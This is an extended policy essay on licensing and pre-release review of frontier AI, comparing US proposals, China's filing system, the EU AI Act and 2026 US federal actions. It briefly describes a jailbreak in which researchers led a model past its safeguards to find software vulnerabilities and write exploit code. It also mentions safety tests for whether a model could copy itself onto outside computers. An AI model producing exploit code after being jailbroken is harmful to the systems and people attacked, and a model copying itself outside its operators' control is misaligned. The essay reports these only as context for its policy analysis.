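Braeutigam showed that uncertainty about how long a review will take can sometimes help a company if the average wait stays the same. Uncertainty about what the reviewer wants usually makes the average wait longer. Suppose a company runs a 21-month trial, and there is a one in four chance that the FDA will find the design inadequate and require another of the same length. On average, the company will spend about 26 months on trials, but it needs enough money for 42 in case it has to run the second.

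Many of the complaints in Makower's survey were of this second kind. Companies blamed delays on disagreements with the FDA over how to measure a device's effectiveness (27 percent) or safety (15 percent). Forty-four percent said that key FDA staff had changed partway through the review, and a new reviewer may want different evidence. Clearer guidance might have prevented some of these disagreements. *Exploring Impediments Imposed by the Medical Device Regulation EU 2017/745* applies Stern's distinction between unfamiliar technology and unclear requirements to medical software in Europe and finds that lack of knowledge especially hinders start-ups.

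The separate effect of unpredictable review times is harder to estimate. Azamatov and colleagues suspect that unpredictability affects investment more than the average length of reviews does, but existing European surveys report only averages and medians. From 2028, notified bodies must publish their median certification times and the share of work they finish on time, which should give researchers a first chance to test this.

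## Proposals to license frontier AI and the effects predicted, 2023 to 2025

Drug approval became a model for AI policy in 2023, soon after ChatGPT made large language models widely known. OpenAI's chief executive asked the US Senate to require licenses for powerful models, and researchers worked out how licensing might operate. Critics predicted that licensing would entrench the largest labs, end open-weight releases and let other countries take the lead. Congress never passed a licensing law, so nobody could test these predictions directly. But some rested on claims about costs and technology that later events could support or undermine.

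### What a license would have required

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, testified in May 2023 in favor of a new agency that would license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could revoke licenses, according to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript*. A model would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether it could copy itself onto outside computers, and independent experts would audit the results. Altman thought a threshold based on the computing used in training would be easiest to apply, but he preferred one based on abilities, such as helping to create new biological agents. He did not think the models of the time needed a license.

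Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who often criticizes the industry, wanted a review like the FDA's before a company released a model to 100 million people. The company would have to show the benefits outweighed the harms, and an agency could recall the model after release. Companies could still release models to a million or even ten million people, which might reveal problems while the problems were still small. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred rules on particular uses of AI and doubted that the United States needed a new agency.

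*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published that July, made the most detailed proposal. Eight of its 24 authors listed OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Cohere's research lab among their affiliations. The paper suggested requiring a license to deploy a frontier model widely, and possibly another to develop one, because someone could steal a model before its release and companies might use it internally. A development license might require a company to protect its models from theft and assess the risks before training. Anderljung and colleagues thought that licensing the models of 2023 could be excessive, and that governments first needed better tests and more expert staff.

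In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed licensing for AI in an outline, published by the Office of Senator Blumenthal, that covered models like GPT-4, which was already on the market, and high-risk uses such as facial recognition. Only licensed companies could work on such models, according to WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023). They would have to test their models before release, manage risks and data, and report serious incidents. The outline included no exemption for small companies and no deadline for licensing decisions.

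At the May hearing, Hawley said that agencies usually end up controlled by the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress didn't simply let people sue. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade. The senators' later outline included both a licensing body, whose staff would face strict conflict-of-interest rules, and a right for injured people to sue.

Later proposals followed drug approval more closely. *Certified Safe*, from 2024, recommended two approvals for the largest AI projects, one before training and one before release.

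| Proposal | What would need permission | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | Any effort above the threshold | Well above those of 2023 |
| Marcus | Release to about 100 million people | Any released on that scale |
| Anderljung and colleagues | Wide release, possibly also development | Those that might pose severe risks |
| Blumenthal and Hawley | Development | GPT-4 and similar models, plus high-risk uses |
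| *Certified Safe* | Large-scale training, then release | The largest projects only |

### Entrenching the largest labs

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching group fast.ai, replied to the July paper in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He argued that under development licensing, a newcomer would need permission to build a model as good as the best existing ones, while the established labs would have full use of their own models, including to build better ones. He concluded that the leaders would pull further ahead, and that companies would try to capture the licensing board because it would have so much power.

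Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a similar prediction in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They described the lobbying for licenses as regulatory capture in itself. Supporters of licensing also recognized the danger. Marcus told the Senate that heavy requirements could keep out "the little players", and Anderljung and colleagues listed both centralization and capture among the possible harms of their own proposal.

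The main reply was a proposal to exempt smaller developers. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) said that companies and open-source projects should be free to build models below a high threshold without licenses or audits. Anderljung and colleagues gave 10²⁶ training operations as a possible threshold and pointed out that a company able to pay for that much computing could probably afford to comply.

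This threshold would have exempted Falcon, one of the most capable open models of the time, which the critics Kapoor and Narayanan used as an example. They estimated that it cost less than $1 million to train. Training used 384 chips for 60 days, which comes to between $0.8 million and $2.3 million at the hourly prices they quote, before any bulk discount. Each chip can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second, so the run used at most about 6 × 10²³ operations, less than 1 percent of the threshold. Even at the lowest of those prices, a run that reached the threshold of 10²⁶ operations would have cost at least $130 million.

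Computing costs would therefore have kept most start-ups away from the frontier even without a license. Altman told the Senate that only a small number of companies would be able to build the most advanced models, and he saw some benefit in the government having fewer companies to watch. Howard also named causes of concentration unrelated to licensing, including Google's data, chips and data centers. A few million dollars in compliance costs probably won't stop a newcomer that has already raised $130 million for computing.

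Licensing delays are a bigger problem for a new company than for an established lab, which can keep selling its last model while it waits for a license to release the next one. A new company may have nothing to sell in the meantime. Large drug companies similarly had income from older products while new ones went through review. An exemption for small models would not help a start-up that wanted to compete at the frontier.

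The exemption could also become harder to maintain as AI improves. Kapoor and Narayanan noted that the cost of training an image classifier to the same standard fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train would cost $10 million a little over four years later. Some of this decline comes from better algorithms, which need fewer operations to reach the same ability. If the threshold stays fixed, dangerous models could eventually fall below it. If the regulator lowers it, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested it might, the rule will cover progressively smaller companies. Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers* described licensing as especially inadequate if it covered only the largest efforts.

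Kapoor and Narayanan thought that licensing would concentrate the industry and that falling costs would make it impossible to enforce. These claims are in tension, because licensed companies can't keep a lasting monopoly if anyone can build a good model illegally. Both could be partly true, since a law might stop an honest start-up but not a criminal or a foreign government. The claim about falling costs was testable, and they supported it with figures. The claim about concentration depended on how a future agency would behave, and they offered no evidence for it from industries that already required approval.

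### Ending or expelling open-weight models

Howard also predicted that licensing would put the best models out of the public's reach. He argued that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can guarantee this of a computer or a pen. A developer that has to ensure safety can therefore offer only a restricted service and must keep the model itself private. If so, companies could not release frontier models with open weights.

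Under the standards proposed by Anderljung and colleagues, if tests found no severe risk but left significant uncertainty, the developer might have to keep the model's weights from high-risk parties and monitor its use for about a year. The developer can do neither once anyone can download the model, and it can't withdraw the copies if someone later finds a danger. An open-weight developer could therefore fail to meet the standards even though nobody had found anything wrong with its model.

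Some supporters of licensing wanted it to restrict the sharing of powerful models. In testimony that Anderljung and colleagues quote, Jason Matheny, head of the research organization RAND, wanted the government to be able to say that sufficiently large and capable models "can't be freely shared around the world". Altman, by contrast, told the Senate that he didn't want to stop the open-source community and would exempt less capable models.

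Altman's exemption would have protected open models like Falcon, but it offered less protection to open models that reached the frontier. The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the Binary* reports that OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek announced comparable models in early 2025, and that DeepSeek's had open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic then released much better closed models, but DeepSeek soon updated its open model and came close to them again. Any threshold low enough to cover the leading closed models would probably have covered DeepSeek's model too.

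An American development license would not have applied to a model that DeepSeek trained in China. The US government could have stopped American companies from offering the model, but it could hardly have removed every copy from the internet. Licensing could therefore have shifted frontier open-weight development offshore even if no laboratory moved, by ending it in the United States while leaving Americans with Chinese open models.

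Howard also predicted that limits on computing would fail because people could pool their home computers to train large models. As evidence, he cited early decentralized training projects and Folding@home, in which volunteers lend computing power to medical research. In 2025, the best open-weight models still came from well-funded companies such as DeepSeek, so a regulator would mostly have dealt with companies it could identify. Volunteers might still train such models in the future, particularly as training gets cheaper.

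Howard preferred rules on harmful uses and on connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) later proposed a compromise in which developers would decide how openly to release each model based on its tested risk. It also found that developers had no commonly accepted standard for deciding when an open release is safe.

### Carpenter and Ezell on an FDA for AI

Daniel Carpenter, the political scientist who led the study of 766 drug applications, and Carson Ezell compared frontier AI regulation with drug approval in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They concluded that simply copying drug approval would suit frontier AI poorly, although they thought governments could overcome some of the problems.

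One problem is defining the product. A drug is a particular compound sold at stated doses for stated conditions, but a developer can retrain an AI model, connect it to new tools or change its instructions after release, and it is unclear which of these changes creates a new product that needs approval. Anderljung and colleagues recommended lighter checks every few months and further tests before large updates, which would make review a continuing process. They also tried several legal definitions of a frontier model and found none fully satisfactory. Stanford HAI's *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (2023) raised the related difficulty that regulators and companies may not agree on what counts as a "dangerous capability" or be able to test for it.

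Carpenter and Ezell also pointed to Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can assign reliable odds to an outcome. A trial with 5,000 patients can show roughly how often a drug damages the liver. A test of an AI model may show that it can help design a pathogen, but not how likely anyone is to use it for that. An AI regulator would have to decide how much risk to accept without the estimates drug reviewers normally have.

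A stolen AI model could harm people who have never used it, before any company applies to sell it. Most dangerous drugs, by contrast, harm the people who take them, so a regulator can prevent most of that harm by keeping the drug off the market. This difference strengthens the case for reviewing AI development as well as release, but reviewing development is more likely than reviewing release to move research abroad.

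Several companies may share responsibility for an AI system, whereas one company usually submits a drug application and is responsible for the evidence. One company might train the model, another adapt it, and a third build it into a product for hospitals. Licensing only the original developer would not cover everything the other companies do, but requiring each of them to get a license would extend the burden to many small firms.

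Requiring experiments and letting regulators refuse approval could still produce evidence that AI companies would not otherwise pay for, as in Carpenter's earlier model. But if the tests reveal little about actual danger, companies would bear the cost and delay of review while buyers gained false confidence. Carpenter and Ezell therefore emphasized improving the tests and learning from other kinds of AI regulation. Anderljung and colleagues had similarly treated standards and expertise as preconditions for strict enforcement.

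Carpenter's drug research also suggests that an honest agency may decide faster on companies it knows well, which complicates the argument about capture. A handful of AI labs would quickly become familiar applicants. The conflict-of-interest rules that Blumenthal and Hawley proposed would not prevent this advantage, because it can arise without anyone behaving improperly. They also would not solve the problem Blumenthal raised at the May hearing, that company scientists would "run circles around" an agency without enough expertise of its own. Higher pay for government scientists and help for first-time applicants would address these problems more directly.

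### Losing the lead to other countries

In 2023, Sam Altman supported licensing but warned that a badly designed agency could slow American companies enough for China or another country to move ahead. By May 2025, he opposed prior approval. Tech Brew's *Sam Altman changes his tune in the Senate* (2025) reports that when senators asked how requiring prior approval would affect the race to lead in AI, he called it "disastrous". Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, reports that he also doubted that government technical standards were needed, though he thought they could help.

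The prediction that licensing would make the United States lose its lead combines two claims: that American companies would move their work abroad, and that foreign rivals would catch up while American companies waited. Anderljung and colleagues warned that strict rules could backfire if developers moved to more lenient countries. They suggested regulating which models people in a country could use, and cited the Brussels effect as a reason to expect companies to comply wherever they worked.

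The value of the American market is a good reason for companies to accept a license for release. It's a weaker reason to keep development in the United States, unless the government also checks how they developed a model before letting them sell it. Access to the market doesn't settle the second claim, because a Chinese company can improve its models without selling any to Americans. An American company could launch in other countries first, as drug companies did, unless its license also covered foreign sales.

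Marcus partly answered the second claim when he told the Senate that research could continue while companies waited to release a model on a very large scale. A company would lose sales during the wait, which could reduce its research budget. Altman said in the same hearing that the United States could use its influence over the supply of AI chips to help persuade other countries to adopt similar standards. Blumenthal and Hawley also proposed combining licensing with limits on exports of advanced models and hardware to rival countries.

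The argument's strength depends on how far ahead American companies are and how much time a review would add. DeepSeek's progress in 2025 suggests that a delay of several months could matter, but it happened without an American licensing law, so it also shows that rivals can catch up for other reasons. Review might also add less time than its critics feared, because companies already test their models before release. Altman said that OpenAI had spent more than six months testing and preparing GPT-4 after training it. Government reviewers might have added little delay if they had worked alongside the company during those months, but a review that began only after the company had finished would have added much more.

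Senator Ted Cruz, who chaired the 2025 hearing, cited Europe as evidence that regulation drives innovation away. He said that EU companies received 6 percent of global funding for AI start-ups, a tenth of what American companies received, and that an EU report attributed the gap to regulation. These figures are weak evidence about the effects of licensing, because Europe did not license general-purpose models and its new rules for them had not yet taken effect. Europe's smaller venture capital market could also explain much of the gap.

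Altman's change of position is weak evidence of his original motives. OpenAI was a much larger incumbent by 2025, so if it had wanted licenses to keep out competitors, it should still have wanted them. But an administration more skeptical of regulation had taken office, and Fortune (2025) contrasted his testimony with the 2023 hearing's focus on safety and regulation. He may have judged that licensing no longer had much chance.

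Altman later moved back toward government testing, and by September 2026 he was saying that close work with safety institutes was increasingly important, according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). The companies still disagreed about whether a reviewer should be able to block a release. In June 2026, OpenAI proposed a federal evaluator without that power, while Anthropic proposed a testing regime, modeled on aviation, in which the government could block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*.

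## AI rules in force in China, the European Union and US states

While American senators were discussing licenses, China began requiring companies to get approval before opening a generative AI service to the public. The European Union and several American states have also passed laws on AI models, but developers there do not need permission to release one. Companies have launched some AI products late in both China and Europe, but there is much less evidence that they moved research because of these rules.

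### How approval works in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which took effect on August 15, 2023, require a security assessment and an algorithm filing for any service with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". Bit Wise points out in *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* that an earlier rule for recommendation algorithms, which had similar wording, let companies file up to ten working days after launch. The new rule therefore looked like simple registration on paper.

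In practice, officials at the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, test a public chatbot or image generator and issue its filing number only once they are satisfied. Scholars disagreed at first about whether this amounted to a license. Lawyers who had guided companies through the process told Bit Wise in 2024 that it could take several rounds of retraining. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) classifies the system as approval before sale.

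A company usually starts with an online algorithm filing, which is largely a formality. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, confirm that generative services still need both this filing and a second one for the model. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide for local companies, sets out the second filing in six steps:

1. The company notifies the provincial cyberspace office and gets a form.
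2. It prepares its documents, which include a security assessment, the rules for labeling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.
3. It tests the model itself and creates accounts for the officials.
4. It submits the documents and accounts to the provincial office.
5. The provincial office checks the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company changes it and applies again. If it passes, the application goes to the national regulator.
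6. The national regulator repeats the review and either issues a filing number or makes the company start over.

Some of the test accounts have the company's extra content filters and others do not, so officials can see what the model produces without them.

The review is mainly about content. The measures require services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and ban violence, obscenity, false information and material that incites subversion or separatism. ChinaTalk's *China's GenAI Content Security Standard* describes how developers have to filter illegal material out of their training data at several stages. A Chinese filing number is therefore poor evidence that a model can't help someone make a biological weapon, which was one of the main concerns of American supporters of licensing.

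### Exemptions, waiting times and the latest count

The measures do not apply to companies or institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can train a model of any size without asking the internet regulator for permission. *平衡与发展* (段, 蔡 and 金, 2023), a law firm's analysis, concluded that this exemption greatly reduced the cost of compliance during development. A company whose app simply calls a model that someone else has already filed must register with the local office but does not have to submit a security assessment.

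Qian reports in *China's AI Landscape* that review usually takes two to five months for a newly developed model and two to three months for a service built on an existing one. The measures set no deadline for review. For a company with a 20 percent cost of capital, a two- to five-month wait reduces a product's value by 3 to 7 percent, though the loss could be larger if a rival releases a better model in the meantime.

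Most developers seem to face this wait only once per model family. Qian found that they rarely filed updates, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share a single entry. This makes the Chinese system much less burdensome than the American proposals that would have required new tests before each large update.

The number of approved services has grown quickly:

| End of | Services filed |
|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 |
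| December 2024 | 302 |
| December 2025 | 748 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 |

The first two figures come from Cui (2025), the third from the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2026) and the last from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Another 955 apps that use a filed model had been registered by October 2026.

The regulator publishes only successful filings, so outsiders don't know how many companies gave up. One lawyer told Bit Wise that a company can't really fail, because it can always adjust the model and try again, but some may keep trying for a long time. In May 2024 a Chinese news outlet counted 305 models, of which about 45 percent had been filed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305, and many of those institutions may never have planned to offer a public service.

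### The wait before the first approvals

Baidu, China's largest search company, unveiled its chatbot Ernie Bot on March 16, 2023, and opened it to the public on August 31, according to The Star's *Baidu, SenseTime among first firms to win China AI approval* (2023). The rules were in force for only the last sixteen days of that five-and-a-half-month wait. Before that, Baidu was waiting for the government to decide what the rules would be, much as Hoechst had waited for a German gene technology law. An invitation-only version let Baidu keep improving the product with real users during the wait.

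The wait may have led to lighter rules. The April draft, *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)*, already required a security assessment before launch. It would also have made companies guarantee the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data, a standard that Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, call effectively impossible. After scholars objected publicly and Baidu lobbied quietly, the final version required companies only to take effective measures to improve the data. Singer and Sheehan attribute the change largely to China's weak economy and to the shock of ChatGPT, which had shown Chinese leaders that their companies were behind.

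Fan (2023), in *Chinese tech heavyweights release new AI language models*, reported that the first group included the start-ups Baichuan, Zhipu and MiniMax and two research institutes, alongside large companies such as Baidu, ByteDance and SenseTime.

Apple waited much longer for approval. It launched Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features for phones and computers, in the United States in October 2024, and planned to use local companies' models in China. MacRumors (2025) cites a Financial Times report that the Chinese regulator was holding up the application because of political uncertainty between the two countries. Approval came in July 2026, according to Caixin's *China Clears Mobile AI Models, Paving Way for Apple Intelligence* (2026).

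The same list included Samsung and five Chinese phone makers, and the regulator had never before cleared models designed for phones, so part of Apple's wait may have been unrelated to its nationality. Still, content review usually takes less than half a year, so it can hardly explain a delay of nearly two years. The regulator can apparently use its power over launches for trade policy as well as content control.

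The Chinese version of Apple's AI tools uses technology from Alibaba and Baidu, according to ChannelNews' *Apple AI Tools Cleared For China Launch With Alibaba And Baidu*. Some of the work on the product went to Chinese companies because of China's restrictions on foreign AI services, not because of the length of the review.

### Why so many Chinese companies develop AI

Many organizations, not just a few large firms, still develop AI under China's approval regime. Pi and colleagues examined the separate algorithm register, which had 5,822 entries from 3,787 organizations by November 2025. About three-quarters of the organizations had only one entry. The five organizations with the most entries, led by Tencent and ByteDance, accounted for less than 2 percent of the total. These counts measure participation. A chatbot with a hundred million users counts the same as one with a hundred, so sales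 or computing power could be far more concentrated.

Subsidies also inflate the count. Shenzhen offers up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm, according to Pi and colleagues. Qian reports that Shanghai's Xuhui district raised its reward for filing a model from 2 million to 5 million yuan (about $715,000) between 2023 and 2025. For a small company, that could exceed the fixed cost of complying with the approval rules. Five provinces, which include the cities with the most generous programs, account for more than 80 percent of filed models. Companies there already had talent and customers nearby, but Qian thinks the payments are large enough to influence where in China a company operates.

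The research exemption best explains why approval harmed development so little. DeepSeek first appeared in the algorithm register in June 2024, seven months before R1 made the company famous, and it did not need a new entry for R1. Chinese regulators may have delayed DeepSeek's first public service, but they had little opportunity to delay R1, which brought Chinese AI close to the American frontier.

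An exemption can't create companies, though. Chinese governments set up an average of 238 new venture capital funds a year between 2013 and 2018, and from 2017 they gave much more of their support to AI. This investment helped build the industry, but Singer and Sheehan note that China was still behind when ChatGPT was released. State money alone was therefore probably not enough. Private companies also do most of the development, while state firms and universities play secondary roles.

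Demand must have mattered too. China had 602 million users of generative AI at the end of 2025 and more than 700 million by the following autumn, according to ABC Color's *China ya registra 1.245 servicios de inteligencia artificial generativa* (2026). Some of those people became users because so many services were available, so this demand was partly a result of the industry's growth. Chinese companies also had most of this market to themselves, because censorship and regulation had long kept out major Western competitors and the measures let the authorities block foreign AI services that break Chinese rules. An American licensing law would not protect American companies at home in this way unless it also kept out foreign models.

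These explanations are hard to separate because no similar country has the same market without a filing rule. The exemption let companies keep doing research, and the protected market, demand and subsidies made so many of them want to.

It is less clear why Chinese companies release so many strong open-weight models. The measures regulate services to the public in mainland China and do not mention publishing a model's weights, so a developer can presumably post the weights on a foreign website without opening a service at home. Open weights also help other Chinese companies, which can build a service on an existing model and get approval sooner. Qian found a surge of such services about three months after R1's release. This helps explain why open models spread in China, but it is a weaker explanation of why developers gave them away. Many of the developers were little known abroad, and a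 free model was a quick way to win foreign users.

Jeremy Howard predicted that licensing would end open releases of the best models. China's experience doesn't refute this, because Howard was writing about licenses to develop models, while China requires approval only for services offered to the public.

Some Chinese companies may also have launched abroad first or shifted toward services for businesses, which face less review. Bit Wise raised both possibilities in 2024, but nobody seems to have counted how many companies did either. Companies that launched abroad first would have been doing what American drug companies did in the 1970s, and their researchers could have stayed in Beijing or Hangzhou.

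### What the EU requires of AI models

The EU's AI Act, which became law in August 2024, sets rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. A developer must write technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of its training data. Most open-weight models are exempt from the first two duties. Developers do not need a licence for general-purpose models under the Act, although it is often described as a licensing system for AI.

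Developers of the largest models have further duties. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold suggested in the American licensing proposals. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition. It must also test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. It does not have to wait for the commission's answer before releasing the model.

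Afterward, the commission can demand information, test a model, fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales and, in serious cases, order it to withdraw the model from the market.

| Date | What applies to general-purpose models |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties begin for new models |
| August 2, 2026 | Commission can enforce them and impose fines |
| August 2, 2027 | Models released before August 2025 must comply |

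The act has separate rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring and medical devices. These rules come closer to requiring approval before release, since some products need a certificate from an outside body, but most developers assess their own systems. In November 2025 the commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028.

The rules for AI models apply once a company places a model on the European market. Research and testing before then are exempt. The duties are the same wherever the company trains its model, so moving a laboratory out of Europe would not avoid them.

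### AI products that came late to Europe

Companies have held back a number of AI products from the EU. These are among the best-documented cases:

| Product | First release elsewhere | Release in EU | Law or reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | Data protection |
| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | Data protection |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 image-reading models | September 2024 | Withheld | Data protection and unpredictable regulators |
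| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | Spring 2025 | Digital Markets Act |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | No specific law |
| Apple's Live Translation for AirPods | September 2025 | December 2025 | Digital Markets Act |

These companies blamed the delays on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs the use of personal data, and the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that makes the largest technology companies open parts of their products to rivals. None of them blamed the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and most of the delays came before those rules applied.

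Neither law requires approval for a chatbot, but regulators have sometimes reviewed products informally before launch. In June 2023, Ireland's data protection authority said Google had not given it enough information about Bard's effect on privacy, and Google postponed the European launch. A year later, the same authority asked Meta to delay training its models on Europeans' public posts. Meta said that without those posts it could offer Europeans only a second-rate assistant, so it offered none for another nine months. A company that could face a large fine after launch may prefer to wait for the regulator's agreement, even if it could legally launch without it.

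A company that releases an AI product without waiting for regulators risks having to withdraw it. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI withdrew the service there for about four weeks.

Meta's reasons for withholding its image-reading models are harder to judge. It told Axios in July 2024 that it was withholding them because of the GDPR's rules on training with European data, not because of the AI Act. Yet it planned to release them in Britain, whose data protection law is almost the same, and said it found British regulators more predictable. In the same month it released a text-only model in Europe trained with well over 10²⁵ operations, enough to count as a systemic risk under the AI Act. The withheld models were smaller and fell below that threshold, so the size of the AI Act's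 burden can't explain the choice.

Apple said the Digital Markets Act could force it to weaken the privacy and security of its products. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition chief, took this as an admission that Apple was using AI to shut out competitors where it was already dominant. The delay in bringing Apple Intelligence to European iPhones may also have been due to the work of adding languages, because the update that introduced it there also added French, German, Italian and Spanish.

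In all of these cases, companies delayed or withheld a launch, in most cases for less than a year. This affected European users and the European companies that wanted to build on the products, but it does not show that anyone moved research out of Europe. Google opened an AI center in Paris in February 2024, seven months after Bard's delayed launch.

Companies had warned that they might leave the EU. In May 2023 Sam Altman said OpenAI could stop operating there if it could not comply with the AI Act, then said two days later that it had no plans to go. That September, OpenAI announced an office in Dublin. The final act differed from the draft Altman had criticized, so his warning may have been sincere and may even have helped to change the law. Even so, OpenAI's later conduct does little to support predictions that the act would drive developers away.

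### State laws in the United States

California governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, in September 2025. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. These developers must publish a report on a model's intended uses and limits by the time they release it. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The law protects employees who report dangers and sets fines of up to $1 million per violation.

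A company can publish its report and release the model on the same day without state approval, so the law should not delay a launch unless the company is late with its own paperwork. The revenue threshold also exempts start-ups from the most expensive duties. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and others, 2026) describes the approach as a way to gather evidence for later policy, with companies choosing their own safety practices and the government checking their claims.

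New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on January 1, 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives companies only 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois has since adopted a similar framework. The three states require much the same documents, so a developer can probably reuse most of its work, although different deadlines and definitions will add some cost.

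### Whether developers left California

The strongest warnings about relocation concerned an earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans, undergo annual audits and be able to shut their models down, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. In August 2024 OpenAI wrote that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state.

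State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills, replied that this made no sense because SB 1047 applied to any company doing business in California, wherever it was based. His reply is convincing for established labs, which would be unlikely to give up Californian customers to avoid an audit. It is weaker for founders who have not yet chosen a city, since they might take the bill as a sign of what California would do next.

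Elon Musk moved company headquarters out of California in this period for reasons other than AI rules. In July 2024 he announced that SpaceX and the social network X would move to Texas, and blamed a state law on schools and gender identity. A month later Musk, who also ran the AI company xAI, supported SB 1047.

OpenAI and Anthropic still had their headquarters in San Francisco a year after SB 53 became law. Both were building or renting data centers in other states, but cheap land and electricity explain that better than the law does. OpenAI had begun its large Texas project before Newsom signed SB 53, and training a model in Texas does not remove a developer's duties in California.

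This is only a modest test of the warnings. SB 53 dropped the audits and new liability that companies had objected to most, and Anthropic endorsed it before it passed. OpenAI also had another reason to stay. In October 2025, a month after the signing, it promised to remain in California as part of an agreement with the state's attorney general, who was deciding whether to oppose its plan to restructure as a more conventional company. Disclosure rules did not push OpenAI out of San Francisco, but its staying there is weak evidence of how it would have responded to a law that could stop a release.

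## US government review of frontier AI models in 2026

In June 2026, the federal government forced Anthropic to withdraw two new models and then helped decide who could use OpenAI's next one, although Congress still had not passed a licensing law. The government relied on export law in the first case and a request in the second. These actions kept the models from the general public for two to three weeks. There is much less evidence that they moved any business or research abroad.

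### The June executive order

Earlier in 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model was good enough at finding software flaws to be dangerous in the hands of hackers. President Trump planned to sign an order on advanced AI in May but shelved it. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* reports that senior aides brought him back to it less than two weeks later. The main change was to give the government access to a model 30 days before release instead of 90. Semafor's *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026) quotes Politico calling the change a victory for the AI industry.

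On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which sets up a voluntary review for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests to decide which models qualify as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model qualifies and can give the government early access to it. The developer and the government can then choose "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, to receive the model before everyone else.

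Under the order, the government can have access to a model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to the other trusted partners, though news reports usually describe the 30 days as a period before public release. If those partners then have the model for two weeks before its public release, the public could get it 44 days after the government did. The actual delay may be much shorter if the government tests the model while the company is still doing its own testing.

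The order does not require the government to reach a decision within the 30 days, and it does not say what happens if officials find a problem. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that developers could decline to take part, and that the review might be too short to identify the risks. The order also relies on existing budgets, whereas extra staff did much to speed up the FDA's drug reviews after 1992.

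Section 3(c) says that nothing in that part of the order authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for AI models. But another section preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, and the administration used one of them ten days later.

### The export directive against Anthropic

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on June 9. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organizations had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch.

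At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a directive that barred foreign nationals from using either model. The directive applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, much as the deemed-export rules do for other controlled technology. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone but kept its older models available.

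The government was worried about a "jailbreak", a way of getting around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that researchers at Amazon had prompted Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic then tried the same tasks on weaker models. Several found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could write the exploit code.

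If those tests were sound, the directive kept foreigners from getting help that a Chinese model already offered. American limits on encryption exports in the 1990s had the same weakness. Anthropic stood to benefit from this conclusion, but some outside experts agreed with it. In *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press story published by AsiaOne, former Facebook security chief Alex Stamos said almost nobody in cybersecurity believed the action had a factual basis.

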